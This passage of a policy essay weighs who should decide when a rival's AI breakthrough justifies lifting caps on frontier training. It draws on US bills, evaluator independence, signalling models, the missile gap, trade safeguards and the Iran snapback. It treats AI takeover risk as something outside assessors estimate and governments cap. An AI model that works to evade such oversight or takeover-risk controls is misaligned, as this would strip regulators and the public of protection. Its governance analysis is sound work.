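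Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that companies can adopt without a law. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them, and The Straits Times reported that the company agreed in October to independent assessment by METR. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Evaluators and auditors can see much of what happens inside a laboratory, but access alone does not give them the authority to stop any of it.

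Three bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the emergency procedure. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full written finding, and can renew the order only on a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

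Sponsors have since revised that bill, and there are now two stronger ones. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

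The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives the final decision to a court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other issues.

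### Whether anyone could relax the limits because of a rival

These proposals are mainly about stopping a dangerous model. A breakthrough exception requires somebody to decide that a rival's progress justifies loosening a limit, and only one of the proposals explicitly provides for such a decision.

| Proposal | Who can impose or enforce a limit | Relaxation because of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Government, or third parties it licenses | None in Parekh's summary |
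| *How to pace the US frontier* | US government, advised by outside assessors | Yes, by the US government |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | No express power, but verifiers weigh a model's benefits |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce and CAISI | None reported, but CAISI could presumably loosen its own limits |
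| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | None reported, but the court weighs the harm of blocking |

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responded to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions. This implies that an exception should rarely be necessary, but it does not settle who would act if the advantage disappeared.

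The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several tentative schemes. In the one it presents as ideal, outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk of causing an AI takeover, and the government caps that risk, for example at an average of about 1% per company per month. The government could tighten the cap if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China accelerated. The post doesn't specify who would determine that China had accelerated, so the decision would presumably fall to whichever part of the government set the cap.

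Relaxing the limit could add a lot of risk. Suppose each company is allowed a 1% chance of causing a takeover each month, and three companies each run the maximum risk for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or 30%. If the government doubles the limit because of a report about China, the chance rises to 52%. If the report is false, there was no reason to accept the extra 22 percentage points of risk. The assessors could tell the government how much riskier the higher limit was, but their access to American companies would not help them check the report about China.

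The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could take rivals into account indirectly, because the bill defines acceptable risk as a level that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh. A developer could argue that keeping ahead of China was one of those benefits, and that a rival's breakthrough had increased it. If a verifier agreed, the developer would have something close to a suspension without a formal declaration. Anthropic's draft leaves room for a similar argument, because losing ground to a rival could count as harm to the public. Drafters who want all such claims to go through one procedure should exclude them from these general tests.

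Restrictions can also lapse at an executive's discretion. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request and later received a "green light" for a broad launch. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that by mid-October the administration had not published the framework behind its approvals. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a competitor's progress affects such a decision.

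A Commerce Department regulator would be reasonably independent in a dispute between two American companies, but not in one between the United States and China, where it would be part of the US government and would in effect be judging its own case. An international agreement would need a separate body to make the finding, though national regulators could supply much of the evidence.

### Capture by companies and governments

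In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people around them earn will eventually apply to join the company, while evaluators paid well by the company's backers have a different conflict of interest. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and notes that supervisors inside banks have the force of law behind them. He also cites a critic's view that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

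Money is the easier part of this objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A regulator could employ 100 evaluators for $40 million a year if it paid each $400,000, the figure Karpf mentions for new recruits at Anthropic. If each laboratory spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a levy of about 0.24% on their combined spending would cover this. The companies would pay for the evaluators without choosing or dismissing them.

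Rules can deal with part of the revolving door. Under the July bill, a verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the industry, and it would lose its licence if that independence were compromised. But the bill also gives verifiers a reason to raise false alarms. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Without a comparable penalty for false alarms, a nervous verifier is safest reporting every doubt. If the same firm had to decide whether to lift a cap, it would probably err in the other direction and keep it.

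The government could capture the process as well. The AI Futures Project warns that judgements about risk are easier to abuse than limits on computing power, because an official could use them to punish a disliked company and nobody could prove the bias. Anthropic's draft may reflect that fear, as Hashim describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. Court review is a sensible protection, but a judge who has to decide technical questions without deferring to anyone may need more time than the parties have. The July bill's compromise seems better suited to emergencies, because an order takes effect first and then has to survive a challenge. If the order suspended an agreement, there would also need to be a limit on what parties could do before the court ruled, since a court cannot undo a finished training run.

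### What a regulator cannot see abroad

An American regulator can put evaluators inside Anthropic but not inside a Chinese laboratory. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes draft legislation under which CAISI would oversee evaluations of foreign competitors' AI systems as well as American ones. But CAISI, like a private company, could usually test only the models a competitor had released.

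This objection is serious when the named rival is outside the agreement, but it applies equally to letting A judge, unless A has intelligence it refuses to share. If the rival is a party, an international panel could have better access than any government, provided that the agreement obliges B to admit inspectors. The WHO lacks such access because it cannot enter a country without that country's permission. If B can turn inspectors away, the panel must rely on A's accusations and B's denials, and its independence adds little.

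### Democratic authority and national security

Unelected officials would decide whether millions of people face a higher risk from AI, and voters could not remove them. Advocates of regulation partly answer this objection by proposing that elected governments set the standard and independent experts apply it. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for nearly that combination, with binding standards set by the government and mandatory audits by independent evaluators (ARI, 2026).

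A breakthrough exception could divide the work in the same way. Elected governments would agree in advance how likely a breakthrough must be before they lift the cap and how far they will lift it, and the panel would only estimate the probability. This works less well if the condition is as vague as "close to automating AI research", because the panel would be setting much of the standard itself. If the panel had to publish its reasons, the parties could at least see this and correct the wording.

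States may still refuse to hand over the decision. The United States rejected the 2024 health amendments in July 2025 on grounds of sovereignty, even though the WHO's recommendations would have remained voluntary. It is hard to imagine the same government letting a foreign panel decide whether it must stay behind China in AI. A panel that could only permit a suspension might be more acceptable, because the United States would still choose whether to use the permission. But the panel could also refuse permission, and a government that fears being held to the cap would object to that.

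That objection would be weaker here too if A kept its right to withdraw. A could no longer declare an exception alone, but it would get a finding that C, D and E were much more likely to believe than its own accusation. A could use that finding to seek their help against B as well as permission to race.

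## Discouraging false alarms

C, D and E have good reason to discount A's accusation, because A could gain from a suspension whether or not B has made a breakthrough. Most directly, A could escape a limit that hurts A more than it hurts the others. For example, if A has just bought chips that it cannot fully use under the cap, every month of restraint costs it money.

A may also want to impress people at home. A government agency can cite a rival's progress when it asks for a larger budget, and a company can cite it when it asks investors for money or politicians for lighter rules. Or A may want to shift blame. A government that wants to leave a popular agreement would rather tell voters that B forced it to, and an executive whose project is failing would rather tell the board that B cheated. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* raises a similar suspicion about the companies'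 calls for restraint, since a coordinated pause could give them a convenient public explanation if their models stopped improving. A rival's breakthrough could give them an equally convenient reason to end the pause.

### What an unsupported claim can tell the others

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender makes a claim that nobody can check and that carries no direct penalty, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

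A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose B's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only A knows the true value. The others want a response exactly as strong as B's progress, so progress of 40 calls for a response of 40. A always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the others took A at its word, A would report 50 when the truth was 40. The others would expect this and subtract 10, so A would report 60, and so on. The others therefore can't believe any exact figure A reports.

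A can still credibly say whether B is above or below 30. The others respond with the midpoint of the range A reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If B is at exactly 30, A would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between them. Below 30 it prefers the weaker response and above 30 the stronger one, so it has no reason to lie about which range B is in.

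| How much stronger a response A wants | The most that A can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact figure |
| 5 points | Whether B is at 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 |
| 10 points | Whether B is at 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

The ranges are widest at the top of the scale, so A's claims are least informative about the most alarming cases. If A wants 10 extra points, it cannot persuade the others that B is at 95 rather than 35. If it wants 25, they will ignore it even when it is telling the truth. B has the same problem with its denials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that claims with no penalty for lying can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but reveal nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss.

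### The missile gap

The model assumes that A knows the truth. In practice, A may be biased and badly informed, as American intelligence agencies were during the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States was. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a December 1957 estimate indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

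The military services made their own estimates and had opposing interests in the result. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for a large one of its own, while a small Soviet force would leave more of the defence budget for the Army and the Navy. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) collects many of the estimates. The table shows the number of deployed missiles or launchers, and its last row comes from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

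| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Air Force | CIA or joint estimate | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 200 | In between | About 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | About 250 | 75–125 | No dissent | 91 |

Satellites settled the question. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Over the next year, better pictures showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the joint estimate put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. A later estimate, published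 by the Office of the Historian, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers, and by then the United States was ahead.

Self-interest explains only part of the overestimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and the Navy stood to gain from a low figure, yet in August 1960 their forecast for the following summer was more than 12 times too high, and the Air Force's was 50 times too high. Their competing interests could explain roughly the fourfold difference between the forecasts, although the services may also have sincerely disagreed about Soviet aims. All three had very little evidence. In a draft briefing from February 1961, a senior CIA official wrote that the agency would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet production and deployment, but thought the missile was too important to leave them out. A panel on AI should be free to say that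 it does not know.

Someone who has made an honest mistake should correct it as evidence arrives. Between August 1960 and September 1961 the Air Force cut its forecast for mid-1963 by 64%, while the joint forecast fell by about 75%. The Air Force did respond to the photographs, but its forecast ended up proportionally further above those of the other agencies than it had started. This looks more like people readily believing what suited them than people inventing numbers, though some officers went further. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, describes an Air Force advisory group that first imagined what horrifying things the Soviets might be doing and then looked for the evidence.

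Private companies had a stake too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the director of the CIA that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six the agency had counted. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support him. It thought his sources might have mistaken tests of shorter-range missiles for ICBM tests, so even this claim could have been sincere.

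The Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth, but hardly anyone at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the Army and Navy had an obvious motive for giving low numbers. C, D and E could make the same mistake with A. They should allow for A's interests, but if that is all they do, they will sometimes dismiss the party that is right.

### Making a pretext cost more than it is worth

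Sincere mistakes are hard to tell from exaggeration, so a clause that depends on catching liars will often fail. An alternative is to make the exception burdensome enough that a party will use it only when it has a real need. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) developed this idea for trade agreements, most of which let a government escape some of its obligations when a domestic industry demands protection.

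In their model, governments cannot predict how strong that demand will be. When the demand arrives, a government compares what it would gain by raising trade barriers with the cost of using the escape clause. If the gain is smaller than the cost, it keeps to the agreement. If the gain is larger, it uses the clause to raise its barriers for a while and then returns to the agreement in good standing. But if both the gain and the cost are above a critical level, it abandons the agreement.

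The penalty for using the clause therefore has to be high enough that governments don't use it all the time, which would mean the agreement achieves little, but low enough that they don't leave when a severe shock comes. Governments accept the penalty voluntarily because doing so preserves their reputation, so the institution only has to check that they have done so. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach, since states know they will not be trapped in a bad bargain.

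In a hypothetical example, a suspension is worth 10 points to A if B has made a real breakthrough, and 3 if A is using B as a pretext. Any fixed penalty between 3 and 10 points for requesting a suspension makes asking worthwhile only when the breakthrough is real. With a penalty of 5, A gains 5 points by asking when the breakthrough is real and loses 2 by asking on a pretext.

However, this penalizes A even when its claim is true. The parties could instead punish only claims that reviewers later judge to be false. Suppose the reviewers catch half of all pretexts but wrongly condemn one honest claim in ten, and A keeps the benefit of the suspension either way. Half the penalty must be more than 3 to deter a pretext, and a tenth of it must be less than 10 to avoid deterring an honest claim, so the penalty must be between 6 and 100.

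| | Real breakthrough | Pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the suspension to A | 10 | 3 |
| Net value with a fixed cost of 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Average loss from a penalty of 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Net value with a penalty of 8 | 9.2 | −1 |

The penalty leaves an honest A much better off than the fixed cost does, and it can also work where a fixed cost cannot. A fixed cost separates claims only by how badly A wants a suspension. That is enough in Rosendorff and Milner's model, because the clause is meant for times of strong pressure at home. But A might badly want a suspension for reasons that have nothing to do with B. If a pretext were worth 12 to A, more than a real emergency, any fixed cost high enough to deter the pretext would also deter the honest claim. A penalty between 24 and 100 could still deter only the pretext, because the reviewers condemn pretexts five times as often as honest claims.

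### When penalties silence honest warnings

The range from 6 to 100 is wide only because the honest claimant in the example knows it is right. More realistically, A has some evidence but is unsure. Suppose a suspension is worth 10 to an honest A if the breakthrough is real and nothing if it is not. If the reviewers punish claims for being wrong, they will condemn honest mistakes half the time, as often as they condemn pretexts. The table shows how likely a breakthrough must be before A will risk a claim.

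| Penalty | Reviewers punish claims that turn out wrong | Reviewers punish only dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27% | 7% |
| 20 | 56% | 20% |
| 50 | 83% | 50% |

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless suspension, the parties should want to act on a 10% chance of a breakthrough. With a penalty of 7, barely enough to deter A from using a pretext, A keeps quiet until the chance reaches 27%. With a penalty of 50, A can stay silent even when a breakthrough is more likely than not. A severe penalty can therefore do as much damage as a very demanding standard of proof, and nobody will notice because A never gives the warnings.

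The last column assumes that the reviewers ask whether A's claim was honest and reasonable given the evidence A had. It also assumes that they still catch half of all pretexts and condemn one honest claim in ten, whether the claim proves right or wrong. A small penalty then does little harm, but catching half of all pretexts would be difficult. The missile gap suggests that reviewers would seldom prove that someone did not believe a claim, so they would need to look for things they can document, such as altered records or contrary evidence that A left out.

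It also helps to penalize only requests for a suspension, not alarms, since an alarm alone lifts no limits. Employees and small parties like E, which could not afford a large penalty, could then still report what they had seen.

### Making A show its evidence

A should have to support its claim before it argues about penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which a party can lie freely with models in which it can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Letting inspectors see original documents brings A's claim closer to the second kind. If A refuses to produce a document that it must have, inspectors can assume the document doesn't help A's case.

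The Air Force's list of suspected Soviet missile sites shows how useful it can be to have other agencies check the evidence. Early in 1960 the list was extensive, but the other agencies had not been able to examine it. A joint committee demanded it, and a working group checked about 95 possible locations. In April the group reported that the Soviet test range was the only operational site, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. The joint estimate then in force projected 35 missiles on launchers by that summer.

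Yet the services disagreed more than ever in August. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and some of its officers insisted that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Disclosure can show that a claim has little support without proving that a rival has nothing. A could also disclose selectively, handing over five genuine intercepted messages and withholding twenty that point the other way, so the inspectors would need access to the whole file.

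The agreement could also require A to open its own laboratories. Inspectors could then check whether A had already scheduled the large training run for which it now claims a sudden need. They could also compare A's progress with B's, since a party that is well ahead has a weaker case for catching up. Inspection would burden an honest A less than one with something to hide, but even an honest A might delay a justified request to protect its trade secrets. If outside evaluators already work in A's laboratories, opening them would add little burden and so would not deter false alarms, although the evidence would still be useful.

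### Compensation and the cheaper way round it

Trade law has the most developed rules for making a government that uses an exception compensate the countries it affects. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a government can restrict imports that cause or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry. Its authorities must first investigate, give interested parties a chance to respond and publish their reasons. A finding that injury is threatened must rest on facts, "not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". The government is then supposed to offer the affected exporting countries trade concessions of roughly equal value. If they cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own.

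However, exporters must wait three years before they can retaliate if imports have risen in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules. The agreement therefore discourages doubtful claims more than strong ones, much as the penalty in A's case does.

In an AI agreement, A could compensate the others with computing time, safety research or money. The richest party would find this easiest and may also be the most eager to race, which is a serious weakness. The drafters could set the compensation as a share of A's computing power, so that a party with more computing power owes more.

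Requiring compensation from parties that use an escape clause also leads them to look for alternatives that don't require it. Bown (2002) reports that governments took only 20 safeguard measures in the agreement's first five years. From 1995 to 1997 alone, they imposed 333 antidumping measures, which are duties on goods that a foreign firm sells at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner explain that antidumping measures are attractive because a government that alleges unfair trade does not have to compensate anyone. Low use of the safeguard clause was therefore poor evidence that governments were keeping their promises.

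If suspending the agreement placed a heavy burden on A but responding to a breach placed none, A would accuse B of cheating instead of claiming that B had made a breakthrough. A could also threaten to withdraw. The drafters need to consider both options when they set the burden for a suspension, and they need to require at least as much evidence for an accusation of breach as for a claim of a breakthrough.

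The drafters could also reduce the number of claims by leaving some room under the cap. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models a system in which verification is possible but costly. Governments may set tariffs as they like below an agreed ceiling and must prove their circumstances only to exceed it. An AI agreement might let each party increase its training runs by 10% without giving a reason, and require proof for anything more. Every party would use the 10%, though, so the drafters would have to set the basic cap lower to allow for it.

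### Making a suspension less attractive

Another approach is to reduce what A can gain by limiting how long a suspension lasts. Trade safeguards may last at most four years at first and eight in total, and a government must gradually relax any meant to last more than a year. An AI suspension would have to be much shorter. If the benefit grows in proportion to the suspension's length, cutting the suspension from 90 days to 30 would reduce the value of a pretext from 3 to 1. But it would also reduce the value of a real suspension from 10 to about 3, and A may need months to prepare and complete a training run. A short limit also does nothing about a run that A completes before the suspension ends.

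Trade law lets a government impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days on a preliminary finding, when delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. The government must refund the money if the full investigation does not support the tariff. The restraint agreement could similarly require A to lock away any model it trained during a suspension if the claim behind the suspension proved false. A would then gain much less from using a pretext, although its researchers would keep what they had learned.

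Releasing all the parties except B, as the sample clause does, stops A from using a suspension to get ahead of C, D and E. The 1930 naval treaty allowed proportionate increases for the same reason. This rule deters A from raising a false alarm if A mainly wants an advantage over those three, but not if it just wants to train larger models. The rule also gives the others a reason to accept a weak claim.

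If A makes a false claim, the parties could also take away its right to request suspensions. Trade safeguards have a milder rule that applies even to honest users. A government that has protected a product for three years must generally wait another three before protecting it again (International Trade Administration, *Trade Guide*). Bagwell and Staiger (2005) found in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that a temporary bar on reuse can leave governments better off.

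An AI agreement would need a long bar on further requests. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real breakthrough each quarter, and a suspension is then worth 10 points to A. A year's access to the exception is worth about 2 points to A, but since reviewers catch only half of pretexts, the threat of a one-year bar reduces A's expected gain from a pretext by only 1 point. To deter a pretext worth 3 points, the bar would have to last more than three years, and the chance of at least one real breakthrough in three years is 46%. The other parties could still request a suspension during that time, but A may be the one watching B most closely. And a party that expects a single suspension to decide the race will not care about losing the right to ask for another.

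### When the rival hides its progress

Every measure that makes A more cautious also makes it safer for B to conceal a breakthrough, which B might do to avoid being the only party held to the old cap. B could keep its best model out of tests or describe automated research as the work of its staff.

A secretive rival may be hiding weakness rather than a breakthrough. Japan's silence in 1938 did conceal enormous battleships, but when Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, strict security concealed how few it had deployed. The deception made the Soviet Union look stronger during the Berlin crisis, but the United States had also started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the first Soviet successes in 1957. An AI company might likewise exaggerate its progress to attract investors and refuse inspections that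 would embarrass it. If C, D and E took its boasts and secrecy together as proof of a breakthrough, they would suspend the cap by mistake.

B therefore needs an incentive to report its own breakthrough, as well as a duty to admit inspectors. Suppose B loses 20 points if a breakthrough is found, but the agreement halves this loss for a party that reports promptly, perhaps by raising the other party's cap by less. If inspectors would discover a hidden breakthrough 80% of the time, B loses 16 points on average by hiding it and 10 by reporting it, so B should report. If they would discover it only 40% of the time, B loses an average of 8 points by hiding it and will probably stay quiet. An extra penalty of more than 5 points for concealment would make reporting the better choice again. The penalty must apply only to hiding the breakthrough, because the cap may allow B to make one.

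## Preventing deadlock in a real emergency

The parties can read the evidence correctly and still act too late if B reaches the threshold while they are deciding. The hypothetical timetable below starts when B is 60 days from automating AI research.

| Stage | Days it takes | Day it ends | Time left before B reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detects signs of the advance | 8 | 8 | 52 days |
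| A prepares its secret evidence for the inspectors | 4 | 12 | 48 days |
| The inspectors check the evidence | 8 | 20 | 40 days |
| The panel and the parties convene | 5 | 25 | 35 days |
| They deliberate and vote | 10 | 35 | 25 days |
| Notice period | 90 | 125 | 65 days too late |
| A restarts the work it had stopped | 20 | 145 | 85 days too late |

Detection and checking take 20 days and the decision takes 15, leaving 25. A 90-day notice period, roughly what the 1936 naval treaty and the NPT require, would make the exception useless, however well the parties vote. Starting the 90 days when A first suspects something would not help, because they would still end on day 98. Notice before a withdrawal gives the other parties time to adjust, but it is much less useful before a suspension that releases nearly everyone and that the parties have already spent weeks discussing.

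Without the notice period, A would be ready on day 55, with five days to spare. If A were allowed to start assembling chips and staff on day 20, when the inspectors finish checking its evidence, it would be ready on day 40. The sample clause has no notice period, but its inspectorate and panel can together take 28 days after an alarm. The clause sets no deadline for the vote, and even if A raised the alarm on day 12 and the parties voted immediately on day 40, A would finish restarting on day 60, just as B reached the threshold.

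In practice, nobody would know that B was exactly 60 days away. If the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 90 days, a process that takes 55 days is fast enough 58% of the time. The three-vote rule detects 82% of real breakthroughs, so only 48% would lead to a suspension in time. If the parties cut the decision from 15 days to 5, and the rush lowered detection to 70%, the process would be fast enough 75% of the time and 53% of real breakthroughs would lead to a timely suspension. A faster decision can therefore produce more timely suspensions even if it misses more breakthroughs, although it may also produce more false alarms.

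### How expecting deadlock weakens restraint

The risk of deadlock can damage the agreement long before any emergency, because A will plan for it. Suppose A gains 2 points each quarter from restraint, a rival has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each quarter, and A loses 100 points if it cannot respond to one. If A expects the exception to fail one time in five, its expected loss is 1 point a quarter, and it should stay. If A expects the exception to fail three times in five, its expected loss is 3 points a quarter, and it does better by leaving, assuming it could then respond in time.

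Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so A would also have to give notice when B was about 120 days from the threshold. In the timetable, that is two months before A detects anything. A party that distrusts the exception therefore has to give notice when a breakthrough is only a possibility.

A could also stay in the agreement and prepare secretly, by hiding chips or training a team for work the agreement forbids. If inspectors discovered this, B would have good reason to think A was about to break the cap, and might speed up its own work. Allowing some preparation in the open would make secrecy less attractive, but A also needs to believe that the exception will work.

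### Acting first and facing review afterwards

One way to save time is to let A act provisionally while the others decide whether it was right. The best-known model is the United Nations Charter's *Article 51*, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and the Council may act at any time.

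The veto has weakened this review. A Council decision on such measures needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member that claims self-defence can block the measures that would end its claim. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it cited Article 51, and the next day it vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but its resolution was not binding.

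Deadlock in the Security Council also protects genuine victims. Like Russia, Ukraine relied on Article 51, and Russia's veto could not remove Ukraine's right to defend itself. A deadlock leaves any state that has already used force free to continue, whether or not its claim of self-defence is honest.

*The Right to Self-Defense Once the Security Council Takes Action* argues that the UN Charter does not remove a state's right of self-defence even after the Council has taken measures, and that any rule to the contrary should be explicit. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore state exactly when A's provisional release ends. It could lapse after 15 days unless two of C, D and E confirm it. Neither A nor B would then have a veto, and a deadlock would restore the cap.

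In the timetable, A could start on day 20 instead of day 35, but there would be more false alarms. If A is honest but wrongly sees a breakthrough in 10% of the quarterly reviews where there is none, it will start a needless release about once every two and a half years. C, D and E would mistakenly confirm only 2.8% of these, so nearly all would end within 15 days. The harm would be small if A could not complete a dangerous training run in that time. If A wanted the cap gone and faced no penalty for misuse, it would claim the 15 days as often as it could.

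### Snapback and the reversed default

The parties could also change what happens if the decision-makers do not agree before the deadline. Under the sample clause the cap stays, but the parties could instead have it lift unless enough of them voted to keep it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a reversed default to restore sanctions. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council had lifted its sanctions in return. Ordinarily, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The "snapback" procedure avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to *continue* the relief. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes four steps:

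1. A participant that considers another to be in "significant non-performance" can take the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

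A veto could only help bring the sanctions back. Under UN resolution 2231, the participant that made the complaint could also stop the countdown by telling the Council that the problem was resolved.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council, citing a uranium stockpile over 40 times the agreed limit |
| 8 September | South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced a resolution to continue the relief |
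| 19 September | The resolution failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's term by six months failed by the same margin |
| 27 September | The 30 days ended and the sanctions returned |

The reversed default worked as its designers intended: two permanent members opposed the sanctions but could not stop them. However, France and the United Kingdom, which had joined in making the complaint, could have guaranteed its success by vetoing continued relief. They did not need to, because only four members supported continued relief. If A could both accuse B and veto a motion to keep the cap, the exception would be self-judging, because A alone could suspend the cap after a 30-day delay.

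### The dispute over whether snapback was valid

Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had returned. In letters summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran and Russia made two main objections. They argued that the three European states could not invoke the procedure because they had broken their own commitments under the deal, and that the Europeans had not properly completed the joint commission stage. The Europeans answered that they had activated that stage in January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this at the time. But they had later suspended the process, as Security Council Report notes, which gave their opponents room to dispute whether the stage was complete.

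The full procedure can take 65 days, which would be too slow for the AI timetable even if everyone accepted the result. The Europeans were also short of time, because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council presidency that month. They relied on the 2020 complaint, which avoided another 35-day stage. A slow first step gives a party in a hurry a reason to skip it or interpret it loosely, which gives the rival grounds to challenge everything that follows.

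An earlier dispute was about who could use the snapback procedure. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the political deal did not change this. Most of the Security Council dismissed the attempt. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a party that has given notice of withdrawal can still raise an alarm or vote.

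Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement. Snapback restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council had to agree on its members by consensus and never did, so the panel had no members for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. France was considering how to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility was a monitoring team outside the Council (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

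This weakness would matter less for an AI suspension, because A needs nobody's help to use a higher cap, but it would still matter for the inspections that are supposed to continue. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, and when sanctions returned, it moved to suspend a new inspection agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. B might likewise expel the inspectors on the day the others suspended the cap.

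### What a reversed default does to the error rates

Suppose the cap lifts unless three of the four parties other than B vote to keep it. If all four vote, two votes to suspend are enough. The difference is much larger when parties fail to vote. The table uses the earlier figures of 80% and 10% for each party, and then assumes each party independently fails to vote 30% of the time.

| Rule | Turnout | False alarm | Detection |
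|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays unless three vote to suspend | Everyone votes | 0.4% | 82% |
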